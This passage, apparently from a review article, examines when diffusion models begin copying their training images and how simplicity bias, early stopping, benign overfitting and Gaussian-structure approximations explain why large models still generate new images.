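The learning rate and batch size also affect how good the images are by the time copying starts. Marion and Wu varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, over a fortyfold range on CIFAR-10. Higher rates and smaller batches (the groups of examples the network processes in one step) both gave better images before copying began. Higher rates also made copying start sooner, but by less than the increase in the rate. Earlier theory had linked large steps to less memorisation at the end of training. Marion and Wu instead saw the benefit during training, and once copying had started, neither the learning rate nor the batch size made much difference.

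### Steps or passes?

In most of these experiments the batch size was fixed, which leaves an ambiguity in the law that τ_mem is proportional to n. If each batch contains B examples, the number of passes through the training set after τ steps is

passes = τB / n

When the batch size B is fixed, copying that starts after a number of steps proportional to the training set size n starts after a fixed number of passes through the data. The obvious interpretation is that a network copies an image once it has trained on it often enough. To test this, researchers have to change the batch size.

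Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition determines when copying starts by putting the whole training set into every batch. Each step was then one pass through the data, so if copying began after a fixed number of passes, it would begin at the same step for every training set size n. Instead, the step at which copying began, τ_mem, still grew in proportion to n for sets of 128 to 512 portraits. The network went through the largest set about four times as often as the smallest before it began to copy. They conclude that repetition does not delay or trigger copying.

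Marion and Wu's results instead point to an onset after a fixed number of passes through the training set. When they kept the training set at 2,048 pictures and raised the batch size from 16 to 128, the onset came proportionally earlier. When they rescaled the number of steps by B/n, the curves for different batch sizes coincided, as did the curves for different values of n.

| Experiment | Training method | Training examples | Batch size | Steps before onset |
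|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues, portraits | Gradient descent with momentum | 128 to 512 | whole set | proportional to n |
| Bonnaire and colleagues, Gaussian mixture | The same, and Adam | 256 to 4,096 | whole set | proportional to n |
| Favero and colleagues, small network | Gradient descent | 128 | 8 to 128 | the same for every batch size |
| Marion and Wu, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 2,048 | 16 to 128 | proportional to 1/B |

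A short calculation explains why the batch size might not matter for plain gradient descent. Each step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the average gradient over the batch. With n training examples and a batch size of B, a given example is in the batch with probability B/n, and when it is there it supplies 1/B of the average. Its expected contribution per step is therefore 1/n, whatever the batch size, and the time the network needs to learn something peculiar to one example grows in proportion to n. This agrees with the first three rows of the table, but the calculation doesn't cover Adam.

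Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which make this estimate larger and the useful part of each step smaller. If noise dominates the estimate, progress per step should grow with the square root of the batch size. With batches eight times larger, copying would then occur about 2.8 times sooner, whereas Marion and Wu's curves imply about 8 times sooner. Adam may therefore account for part of the disagreement, but probably not all.

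The experiments also cover different ranges. Marion and Wu's largest batch held only 6 per cent of their training set. Larger batches may hasten copying up to some size and then have no further effect, which would make both results correct. The small-network test counts against this, since it showed no effect even between batches of 8 and 128. However, that network had a single hidden layer and learned from artificial data. None of the three groups varied n and B independently, with both training methods, on one large image network, which would probably settle the question.

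The number of passes through the training set can't be the sole cause of copying, given the runs with the whole set in each batch. The number of passes at which copying begins also differs between networks. The network trained on 1,024 portraits had produced no copies by step 190,000, after 95,000 passes through its training set, whereas Gu and colleagues' EDM mostly produced copies after 40,000 passes through 1,000 pictures.

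### An unexplained rise and fall

Based on the two earlier papers, Marion and Wu expected the generated images to move closer to the real distribution until copying began and then move away from it. They measured the distance with FID and with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features of two sets of images onto random lines and measures how far one set of values must move to match the other.

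In the representative run, with 92 million parameters and 2,048 training pictures, the distances from the generated images to the training pictures and to the held-back pictures both fell, rose and then fell again. For part of the training, the network had a low training loss but generated images whose distribution was far from the real one. The two distances moved together, whereas ordinary overfitting would have widened the gap between them.

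Researchers call such a curve double descent, a term from supervised learning, where the error on new data can fall, rise and fall again as networks grow or train for longer. Marion and Wu don't think the usual explanations apply here, because those concern a gap between training and test performance. They considered whether the network learns coarse structure, which matters at high noise, before fine detail, which matters at low noise, but they found no meaningful pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They did not see the effect on ImageNet. They point out a similar bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curve for 1,024 portraits, which the earlier paper had not remarked on.

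Until someone explains the bump, it is a reason not to choose a stopping time from the loss alone, since the loss can be low while the images are unusually poor. The distances can't detect copying, though, because the training and held-out images are drawn from the same distribution, so anything close to one set is about equally close to the other.

### Training on after copying starts

If an overparameterised network keeps training after τ_mem, it copies more. This happened in the experiments on faces, small photographs and text, and in the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. In Marion and Wu's runs, the share of copies rose more slowly for larger training sets. None of the three groups reports a network that began to copy and later went back to making new images. The second fall in Marion and Wu's distances is not such a recovery, since a network that copies can also have a low distance.

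Late recovery does occur in other settings, such as grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes how a network first memorises its training data perfectly, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then quite suddenly generalises almost perfectly. Researchers first saw this in networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The correct rule and a memorised table of answers fit the training data equally well, so a network can move from the table to the rule without losing training accuracy. A diffusion model cannot recover this way, because moving from copying to the right denoiser would increase its training loss.

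The apparent exceptions are networks that never reach the empirical score. Some are too small for their training sets, and others may take training steps too large to settle there. Marion and Wu cite a theoretical result that gradient descent with a high learning rate can't converge to a minimum as sharp as the one that produces copies. Neither case involves recovery from memorisation. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) and work by Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues take complementary theoretical approaches to idealised networks, and both also predict that learning comes first and copying later.

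### Is the question resolved?

Marion and Wu argue that early stopping and the law for τ_mem have "largely resolved" the question of why large diffusion models do not memorise. The disagreement about batch size hardly affects this argument, because a larger dataset delays copying whichever side is right.

The argument rests on a long extrapolation. The experiments that show the law most clearly used up to about 16,000 images, whereas Stable Diffusion trained on 160 million, roughly ten thousand times as many. Favero and colleagues tested a prediction over a factor of eight. Marion and Wu present the extension to most practical training as a conjecture. This is plausible because the law has held for several kinds of data and network, but nobody has observed a model of Stable Diffusion's size reach τ_mem.

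The law also describes the training set as a whole, whereas deployed models copy individual images. Duplicates increase an image's weight in the loss, so by the reasoning behind the law, a network should begin to copy an image that occurs 100 times about 100 times sooner than one that occurs once. This fits the finding of Carlini and colleagues that most of the images they extracted from Stable Diffusion had many near-duplicates. It doesn't explain why Imagen copied three images that each occurred only once.

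Even after duplicates are removed, some training examples are more likely to be copied than others. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on strings of 16 symbols from an artificial grammar, which builds each string by expanding larger units into smaller ones. They made some of the grammar's rules more common than others and used 20,000 training strings out of about 6.4 billion possible ones. The models copied strings made of common pieces first, even when every training string was different. Copying started later when the dataset contained more of the rare pieces, especially when the rare choices concerned the larger units. The researchers also found that image models copied typical examples first.

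Their results also reveal a cost of early stopping that a count of whole copies misses. They measured how often the pieces of a generated string appear in the training set, beyond what chance would produce:

λ = (share of generated pieces found in the training set − f) / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of all valid pieces that the training set contains. If the training set contains 20 per cent of them, 20 per cent of the pieces a fair generator makes should match it. A model whose pieces match 36 per cent of the time has λ = 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, as if it copied one piece in five. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models overproduced common pieces while exact copies of whole strings were still rare. A model stopped at that stage makes new strings, but they are less varied than the data. Kaiser and Kollmann cite work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which generated samples came unusually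 close to the training data while the loss on held-back data was still falling. A developer who watches only for the training loss and held-back loss to separate would miss this.

*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise at all, and how and why they would. Doubting that they generalise at all seems too strong after the Gaussian-mixture experiment, where the researchers could compare the output with the true distribution. However, success in that eight-dimensional experiment does not establish that the models would also succeed with photographs.

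The second doubt is fair, and Marion and Wu largely share it. They want researchers to study what networks learn before copying begins, instead of the absence of copying. The law for τ_mem gives the time available for that learning, but not what is learned. A network trained for only ten steps doesn't copy its training set either, but its output is close to noise. By about step 100,000 the denoiser is near the right one, even though a denoiser that copies would have a lower loss. Some property of the network, the training method or the data must account for this.

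## Simplicity bias in supervised networks, and why it works differently in diffusion models

Researchers first proposed simplicity bias to explain supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict labels from inputs. An overparameterised classifier can fit every training label and still classify new inputs well, supposedly because many functions fit the training labels and networks tend to find a simple one. The explanation for diffusion models has to be different, because only one function minimises their training loss, and that function copies the training set.

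### Many functions fit, but networks favour a few

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, trace the puzzle to an experiment that Zhang, Bengio and others published in 2017. Zhang's team gave the pictures in a standard dataset random labels, so that there was no pattern to learn, and popular networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly. With the real labels, the same networks did well on new pictures, even without the usual safeguards against overfitting. So these networks can represent functions that fit the training labels but fail on new pictures, yet when trained on real labels they find functions that generalise.

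Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied untrained networks to explain why deep learning generalises. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function that the network computes with that setting. Many settings can give the same function. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes the function f.

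They estimated P(f) for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, nearly all of which the network can represent. They drew up to ten billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in about 1 per cent of the draws.

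The common functions were simple in the sense that their 128 outputs, written out as a string, compress well. A result from algorithmic information theory predicts this pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the length in bits of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Any bias must take this form, but the result does not prove that a network is biased. The evidence for the bias comes from the experiment. After training on some of the inputs, the network also made more errors on the remaining ones when the target function was more complex.

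Networks learn by gradient descent and not by random draws, so the bias might not survive training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on handwritten digits. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method. They trained networks from a million random starting points to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images, and recorded how each network labelled 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label those. They compared the results with what random parameters would give if one kept only the settings that fit the training labels. (Drawing such settings directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a standard approximation to very wide networks.)

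SGD and random sampling favoured the same functions. A few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability under each method, and the average error was 1.88 per cent with SGD and 1.61 per cent with random sampling. Other training methods, including Adam, gave similar results, as did tests on film reviews and pictures of clothing. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the bias is present before training and that the choice of training method has smaller effects. The tests covered only two-way classification, with at most 100 new items each.

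### How strong the bias has to be

To test whether networks generalise because they prefer simple functions, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of that preference in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*). In networks that use the tanh function, larger random starting weights weaken the preference. They again used seven yes-or-no inputs and trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible cases.

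The networks with small starting weights generalised well on simple targets. Those with starting weights eight times larger did much worse, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. A learner that picked randomly from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training cases did no better than chance. All three learners did badly on very complex targets.

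Even a bias of 10²⁵ towards simple functions can be too weak, because there are so many complex ones. The number of functions with a description of K bits grows roughly as 2^K, so those that need 100 bits outnumber those that need 50 by about 10¹⁵ to one. If P(f), the probability that a random network computes f, falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If P(f) falls more slowly, the network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one.

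This is the best evidence that simplicity bias causes generalisation, though changing the starting weights may also alter other aspects of training. The researchers saw the same pattern with digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, where they could estimate the bias only roughly. They say their methods suit classification with discrete functions, and they leave regression with continuous functions for later work. A denoiser is a continuous function that a network learns by regression, so the evidence applies to diffusion models only by analogy.

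### Short, smooth or small

The papers on simplicity bias use "simple" in at least three senses. A function can be simple because it has a short description, whose length K(f) measures. It can be simple because it is smooth, meaning that its output changes little when its input changes a little. It can also be simple because it has a small norm, meaning that its parameters, or its coefficients in some other representation, have a small sum of squares.

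A function can have a very short description and still be far from smooth, as sin(1,000,000x) is. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, the copying denoiser tanh(x/σ²) has a shorter formula than the right denoiser for uniform data, but it is much steeper at low noise. A preference for short formulas would therefore favour copying there, even though a preference for smooth functions would oppose it. With 50,000 photographs, a description of the copying denoiser has to include the photographs, so it may well be longer than a description of the right denoiser.

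What counts as the best short description also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the function with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the function + n × extra bits per example

The extra bits are needed to correct the function's wrong predictions. Suppose a crude function takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a better one takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The crude function gives the shorter total up to 2,250 examples, and the better one does after that. In experiments with coloured digits, networks could rely on colour (easy to use but less reliable), the digit's shape, or watermarks that they had to memorise. As the training set grew, they changed which features they relied on in the order that this calculation predicted.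 More data first helped, because the networks learned to use shape, and could later hurt, because they began to memorise the watermarks too.

### Benign overfitting

For decades, statisticians expected the error on new data to form a U as a model gets larger, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits the noise in its training data. With large networks, and with several simpler methods, the error often falls again once the model is large enough to fit every training example, which is called double descent in model size. (Marion and Wu observed double descent over training time, with the network's size fixed.) After the second descent, the model has fitted the noise in the labels but still predicts well. This is called benign overfitting.

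Linear regression shows how this can happen. If the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many linear functions fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. *Deep learning*, a 2021 review of the statistical theory, attributes this bias to the training algorithm rather than the data. The algorithm selects one of the functions that fit equally well. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the review splits the fitted function into a simple part, which does the predicting, and a spiky part, which passes through the noisy labels.

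The spiky part does little harm only with certain kinds of data. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows that the inputs must vary in many more directions than there are examples, and that most of these directions must have little variance. The smallest-norm function can then fit the label noise through tiny slopes in many low-variance directions. A new input has small, unrelated values in those directions, so together they barely change the prediction. With other norms, according to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), the same kind of fit can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, or the reverse.

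### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity argument has a gap. Classical learning theory's theorems about simplicity concern the whole class of functions from which a method chooses. If that class is small enough, the training error is probably close to the error on new data, even if every function in the class is complicated.

The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the single function the network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this to generalisation for any of the usual meanings of "simple". Description length depends on the language used, and a norm depends on how the function is written. They argue that the word "simplicity" has taken the place of a proof and makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar methodological principle.

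The best candidate for such a theorem is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of a method that samples functions from a prior. In the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, ε is the average error on new data and U is the set of functions that fit all n training labels:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

P(U) is the probability that a random setting of the parameters fits the training set, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. For n = 10,000 binary labels and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is about 5 per cent if P(U) is e^(−500). If the labels are random, P(U) is typically about 2^(−10,000) and the bound is 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

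The theorem holds for any prior, including one that favours complicated functions. The bound is useful when the prior matches the data, so simplicity matters only if the data are simple in the same sense as the prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard that match as the assumption that still needs explaining. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), by contrast, treats such bounds as a good account of why very large models generalise.

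Both sides can accept the mathematics but differ over whether an explanation may assume that real data are simple in the relevant way. Valle Pérez and colleagues stated this assumption as a premise, so the objection applies less to their argument than to shorter versions of it. For pictures, there is also some direct evidence that the match between a network's bias and the data matters. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network removed noise much less well from faces with rearranged pixels. Its bias suited faces in their usual arrangement, so how well it worked depended on the data as well as the network.

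### One minimiser instead of many

In supervised learning, the training loss depends only on the function's values at the n training inputs. What the function does elsewhere is free, which is why there are ties to break. In denoising score matching, the Gaussian noise can in principle move a training example anywhere. At noise level σ, the amount by which a score function s exceeds the lowest possible loss is

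∫ p̂(x; σ) ‖s(x, σ) − ∇ log p̂(x; σ)‖² dx

The density p̂ of the noisy training set is positive at every x, so any continuous function that differs from the empirical score anywhere has a higher loss. The empirical score is therefore the only minimiser, and there are no equally good fits for a simplicity bias to select among. In the terms of Mingard and colleagues, the empirical score is the only function left once we discard imperfect fits, so its prior probability no longer matters. A bias towards simple functions can still slow the network's approach to the empirical score or prevent the network from reaching it.

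This argument is exact for the ideal loss, but the loss hardly constrains the function where noisy examples almost never fall. In the example with training points at −1 and +1, the density at x = 0.2 is about 3 per cent of its height at a training point when σ is 0.3. When σ is 0.1, it is about 10⁻¹⁴ of that height, and no training run would ever produce such an input. At low noise, a function could therefore return a training example whenever the input is close to one, denoise all other inputs correctly, and have almost no excess loss. However, a sampler passes through higher noise first, where noisy versions of training images and new images overlap, so the function cannot both return the training images and denoise the new ones correctly.

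Many functions can still tie for the lowest loss if a developer reuses a fixed set of noise vectors throughout training. With ten vectors for each of n images, for example, the loss depends on only 10n fixed inputs, as in ordinary regression. Many functions can fit them all, so the result could depend on which of these functions training tends to find. Developers normally draw fresh noise at every step. A run still uses a finite number of draws, but each new batch tests the function at new points, so training keeps changing a function that fits only the earlier ones.

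The argument also changes if the network is too small to represent the empirical score. The lowest loss it can reach may then belong to a function that does not copy the training data. If there are several such functions, simplicity bias could determine which one the network learns. But this applies only to networks that are too small to copy.

### How much data it would take to fit both

A near-perfect fit to the training set could still be harmless if the empirical score were close to the population score. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, calculate how many training examples that would take. They consider a score function whose expected squared distance from the empirical score, summed over noise levels, is at most 1/32. If its distance from the population score is also at most 1/32, then for a sufficiently small lowest noise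 level σ,

n ≥ (8√d σ)^(−d′/2)

Here d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which for data on a smooth surface is the dimension of the surface. The result holds for every network architecture. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with d′, and no number is enough if training continues down to zero noise.

The proof uses the fact that, given a function close to the empirical score, the sampler generates a distribution close to the noisy training set, and given one close to the population score, it generates a distribution close to the noisy true distribution. If one function is close to both scores, these two distributions must be close to each other. But at low noise, the noisy training set lies almost entirely within small balls around the n examples. Those balls can cover the true distribution only if there are enough of them, and the number needed grows exponentially with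 the intrinsic dimension.

(The paper also has a simpler result about the sum of the two losses at a single noise level. Its proof treats the score function as fixed in advance, so it does not cover a network trained on the same data. The main theorem does.)

For CIFAR-10, the bound is weaker than its formula suggests. Here 8√d is about 443, so the bound is trivial unless σ is below about 0.0023. At σ = 0.001, it requires about 3,400 examples if the intrinsic dimension is 20, and about 12 million if it is 40. Farghly and colleagues mention that developers commonly stop at a diffusion time of 0.001 or 0.00001. In the paper's noise process, these times correspond to σ of about 0.045 and 0.0045, where the bound is still trivial for images of this size. Their conclusion that benign overfitting is impossible in most practical settings therefore relies more on how the bound grows, and on their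 other evidence, than on its value for a typical image model.

The theorem also sets a very strict standard for a good fit. In terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 1/32 is about 0.000015 bits per pixel value for a CIFAR-10 picture. A model can miss that standard on both counts and still generate good images and fit its training set fairly closely. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out models like those Kaiser and Kollmann studied, which overfitted without copying.

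### One direction without training variance

Why overfitting harms diffusion models is easiest to see along a direction in which real data vary but the training examples do not. Such directions always exist when the number of training examples, n, is smaller than the dimension of the data, d. For example, a thousand CIFAR-10 pictures vary in at most 1,000 of the 3,072 dimensions.

Farghly and colleagues use a noising process that also shrinks the data, x = αx₀ + σε. If α² = 0.99, σ² = 0.01, and the true data have mean zero and variance 1 in this direction, the noisy data have variance 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. The score of a Gaussian is a straight line through zero with slope −1/variance, so the true slope is −1.

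In the training set, everything in this direction is noise, so the variance is only 0.01 and the fitted slope is −100. On new data, whose variance here is 1, the squared error is

(−100 − (−1))² × 1 = 99² = 9,801

The network has learned to treat all variation in this direction as noise and remove it, whereas the right denoiser would keep almost all of it.

Now consider ordinary regression, with the same clean examples as inputs and a target slope of −1. The training inputs contain no variation in this direction, so the loss says nothing about the slope. The smallest-norm solution sets it to zero, for a squared error of 1. If the real data varied only a little in this direction, with a variance of 0.0001 for instance, the error would be just 0.0001, and overfitting would be benign. Diffusion training leaves no such freedom, because the added noise supplies inputs in every direction and the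 loss fixes the slope at −1/σ². As σ goes to zero, the slope grows without limit. (A direction in which the real data do not vary at all causes no error, because the fitted and true slopes are then the same.)

### A U without a second descent

The same calculation shows what happens as a linear network gets wider. Farghly and colleagues study a random-feature network without the usual nonlinearity: the first layer applies fixed random weights to the input, and only the second layer learns. Let h be the number of hidden units. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, and with h and d both well above n, the average squared error per dimension at the noise level used above is approximately

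9,801 × (min(h, d) − n)/d + max(0, 1 − h/d)

The first term is the error from directions that the network can represent but has no data for. The second is the error from directions that it is too narrow to represent. Once there are more hidden units than training examples, each extra unit removes an error of 1 and adds an error of 9,801, until h reaches d. Beyond that, extra units change nothing, because every wider network has the same unique best function. Extra units do reduce the error of a very narrow network, so as width increases, the error falls, then rises, then stays level.

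Image networks behaved similarly. The researchers trained a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for diffusion, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for a million steps. They tried seven widths from 2 to 128 base channels, a roughly 4,000-fold range in the number of parameters, and tested each network on 10,000 held-back pictures. The narrowest networks produced poor images, those of intermediate width produced good new ones, and the widest reproduced the training set. As width increased, the error on held-back pictures fell and then rose, and so did a measure of how probable the model makes them. With only seven widths and one small training set, the experiment cannot rule out a second descent in still wider networks, but the unique minimiser is a reason not to expect one.

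Farghly and colleagues also plot two nonlinear random-feature networks side by side, one for regression and one for diffusion, and only the regression network shows a second descent. This comparison is not very convincing, because the diffusion network was never large enough for a second descent to be expected. The regression network had 100 training examples and up to 400 hidden units, and its error peaked near the point where it could first fit all the examples. The diffusion network had at most 10,000 hidden units for 20,000 examples, each with ten noise draws, which made 200,000 noisy inputs.

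*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* also finds that overfitting is benign in regression and malign in diffusion, although diffusion training consists of regression problems.

### Sharing one network across noise levels

If fitting the training set is harmful, something must stop large networks from doing it. One candidate is training a single network for all noise levels. Farghly and colleagues analyse the extreme case, a linear network that must use the same slope at every noise level.

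With two noise levels, σ² = 0.01 and σ² = 0.99, weighted equally in the loss, and α² = 1 − σ² as before, separate networks would learn slopes of about −100 and −1 in the direction without training variance. A shared network learns a slope of −2, because the average noisy variance is 0.5. At the lower noise level, its squared error on new data is 1 instead of 9,801. In a direction where the training data have a variance of 1, the noisy variance is 1 at both levels, so the shared network learns the correct slope of −1.

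At low noise, fitting one function to several noise levels has the same effect as ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the slopes. This happens without an explicit penalty in the loss, and it prevents the network from reaching the empirical score however long it trains. But if the data have a variance other than 1, the right slope differs between noise levels, so a single slope can't be right at all of them.

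The researchers checked this with a U-Net that received no information about the noise level. They trained it on a range of diffusion times starting at 0.1 and measured its error at 0.1. As they widened the range, the training error rose. The error on held-back pictures first fell and then rose, so sharing one network across diffusion times helped only up to a point.

Practical networks receive the noise level as an input, so they can respond differently at each level and the penalty is weaker. It does not prevent copying, since Gu and colleagues' EDM, a single network for all noise levels, eventually copied most of a small training set. In such networks, a preference for functions that change smoothly with the noise level probably delays copying more than it blocks it.

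### Stopping before the slope gets steep

Even when nothing prevents the perfect fit, gradient descent takes time to get there. Farghly and colleagues calculate this for the linear network in the limit of very large width, at a single noise level and with all slopes starting at zero. In the direction without training variance, the slope after training time τ is

−(1/σ²)(1 − exp(−2σ⁴τ))

In a direction where the training data have a variance of 1, the slope is −(1 − exp(−2σ²τ)). The correct value is −1 in both directions. With σ² = 0.01, the two slopes develop as follows.

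| Training time τ | Slope with training variance 1 | Slope without training variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.63 | −1.0 |
| 100 | −0.86 | −2.0 |
| 5,000 | −1.0 | −63 |

At τ = 100, the network has learned most of what it can from the data, and the error in the direction without data is still about 1. The large error comes much later. Farghly and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded as the noise level goes to zero if training stops at a time of order 1/σ². The overfitted slope takes a time of order 1/σ⁴ to develop, so the interval between these two times grows as the noise falls.

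The U-Nets also had a best stopping time. When the researchers stopped training at that point, the error on held-out images no longer grew with the number of parameters. This agrees with Marion and Wu's finding that larger networks produced better images before copying began.

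## Evidence that diffusion models learn simple statistics first

In the linear network that Farghly and colleagues analysed, gradient descent learned the directions in which the training data vary long before it overfitted the other directions. Image networks are nonlinear, but early in training they behave almost linearly. At that stage they rely on the mean of the data and on its covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. They use more complicated patterns only later. In most of this work, "simple" means depending only on low-order statistics such as the mean and covariance. In experiments with artificial grammars, a rule is simple if it involves only a few neighbouring symbols.

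### The best denoiser for Gaussian data

Take a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance λ, and add noise of variance σ². The noisy value x and the distribution itself both carry information about the original number. The best estimate is an average of x and μ, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

D(x, σ) = (σ²μ + λx) / (λ + σ²) = μ + (λ / (λ + σ²)) (x − μ)

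The weights do not depend on x, so the denoiser's output is a straight-line function of x. For Gaussian data in many dimensions, we can rotate the axes until the components are independent and apply the same formula along each one. With σ = 1, the denoiser keeps 80 per cent of the deviation from the mean along an axis with variance 4, but only 1 per cent along an axis with variance 0.01. The covariance determines the axes and their variances, so the function depends only on the mean and the covariance at a given σ.

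This formula still gives the best linear denoiser for photographs, although the best denoiser overall is not linear. The average squared error of a linear denoiser depends only on the mean and covariance of the images, so it is the same for photographs as for a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance.

In the earlier example, the training points at −1 and +1 have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Gaussian denoiser is x/(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.3, it returns 0.18 for the noisy value 0.2, which is close to the right answer for uniform data, 0.20, whereas the copying denoiser returns 0.98. A network that stopped at the Gaussian denoiser would therefore not copy the training points, but its samples would follow a bell curve, and about a third of them would fall outside the interval that contains all the real data.

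### How close trained networks come to it

At high noise, every correct score is nearly Gaussian, including the empirical score. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, show this by expanding the weights that the empirical score gives to the training examples. When σ is much larger than the spread of the training set, the weights are almost equal:

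wᵢ(x) ≈ (1/n) [1 + (x − μ)·(xᵢ − μ)/σ²]

Averaging the examples with these weights gives μ + Σ(x − μ)/σ², where Σ is the covariance matrix. The Gaussian denoiser reduces to the same expression at high noise. A network that matches the Gaussian denoiser at high noise could therefore still be learning to copy the training examples, so comparisons at lower noise levels are more informative.

Wang and Vastola compared the Gaussian score with the scores of three trained EDM models, one each for CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces. They divided the squared difference between the two scores by the squared size of the network's score. EDM's noise levels run from 0.002 to 80, and this ratio was below 1 per cent at every level above about 1.08. The agreement extends to much lower noise than the expansion can justify. It is a looser match than the ratio suggests, though, because at these levels most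 of the score points from the noisy image back towards the centre of the data. At σ = 1.08, a ratio of 1 per cent allows the two denoisers to differ by about 0.1 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, measured how close the network is to linear. They added two noisy images, divided the sum by √2 to keep the noise level the same, and checked whether the network's output equalled the sum of its outputs for the separate images, also divided by √2. They also trained a linear function at each of ten noise levels to approximate the network. For a network trained on faces, both the linear function and the Gaussian denoiser were within 0.05 of the network's output per pixel value (root-mean-square) when σ was above 20 or below 0.1. Between those levels, where most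 of the recognisable content of a picture forms, the network was clearly nonlinear, but the Gaussian denoiser still approximated it better than the perfect-fit denoiser did.

The close match at low noise means little, since a good denoiser hardly changes an almost clean picture. Below σ = 0.05, a function that returned its input unchanged would pass the same test. Wang and Vastola report that the Gaussian approximation fails at low noise, which is compatible with the close match because the score depends on the small correction that the denoiser makes. At σ = 0.02, a difference of 0.01 per pixel value amounts to about a quarter of the squared size of the score. Wang and Vastola also used pure noise centred on zero as their test points, which at low noise means nearly uniform grey images rather than photographs.

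Li and colleagues found that networks trained on 35,000 or 70,000 faces, which generalised, behaved more linearly than networks trained on 1,094 or 68, which copied. They conclude that networks that generalise have a bias towards the Gaussian structure of the data. In support, they report that the linear approximation of the network was almost identical to the Gaussian denoiser. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best linear approximation of the right denoiser is the Gaussian denoiser for any data. Their finding that the linear approximation leaves out little of the network's behaviour is more informative. However, nobody knows the right denoiser for faces, so the network may be no more linear than that denoiser.

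Mixtures of Gaussians allow a finer comparison because they range from the Gaussian model, which has one component, to the empirical score, which has one per training image. Wang and Vastola grouped the CIFAR-10 images into clusters and fitted one Gaussian to each. At low noise, adding components brought the mixture's score closer to the network's up to about 100 components, far fewer than the 50,000 training images, and then made the match worse. So the network had learned more than the overall covariance but much less than the individual images.

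The Gaussian model also predicts the early part of image generation. Starting from the same noise, its path stayed close to EDM's until σ had fallen to about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and 4.4 for the two kinds of faces. Its images had roughly the same colours, layout and shading as EDM's, but different edges and textures. Pixel by pixel, they were closer to EDM's images than the images from the empirical score were. Wang and Vastola sped up generation by replacing the first steps with a single formula, which cut the number of network evaluations by 15 to 30 per cent and raised the FID by less than 3 per cent.

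This partly explains why two networks trained on separate sets of faces turn the same noise into similar pictures. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so networks that learn those statistics will produce pictures with similar overall composition.

### The Gaussian stage in training

Wang and Vastola also followed EDM networks during training and tested them on noisy versions of real images. At noise levels of 1.5 and below, the network's score first moved towards the Gaussian score and then slightly away from it. Its distance from the empirical score fell throughout. This alone is not a sign of copying, because a network that is learning the population score also gets closer to the empirical score at first. On handwritten digits, the network first came close to a single Gaussian, then to a mixture of two Gaussians, and then to a mixture of five. Li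 and colleagues likewise found that highly overparameterised networks go through a Gaussian stage before they memorise.

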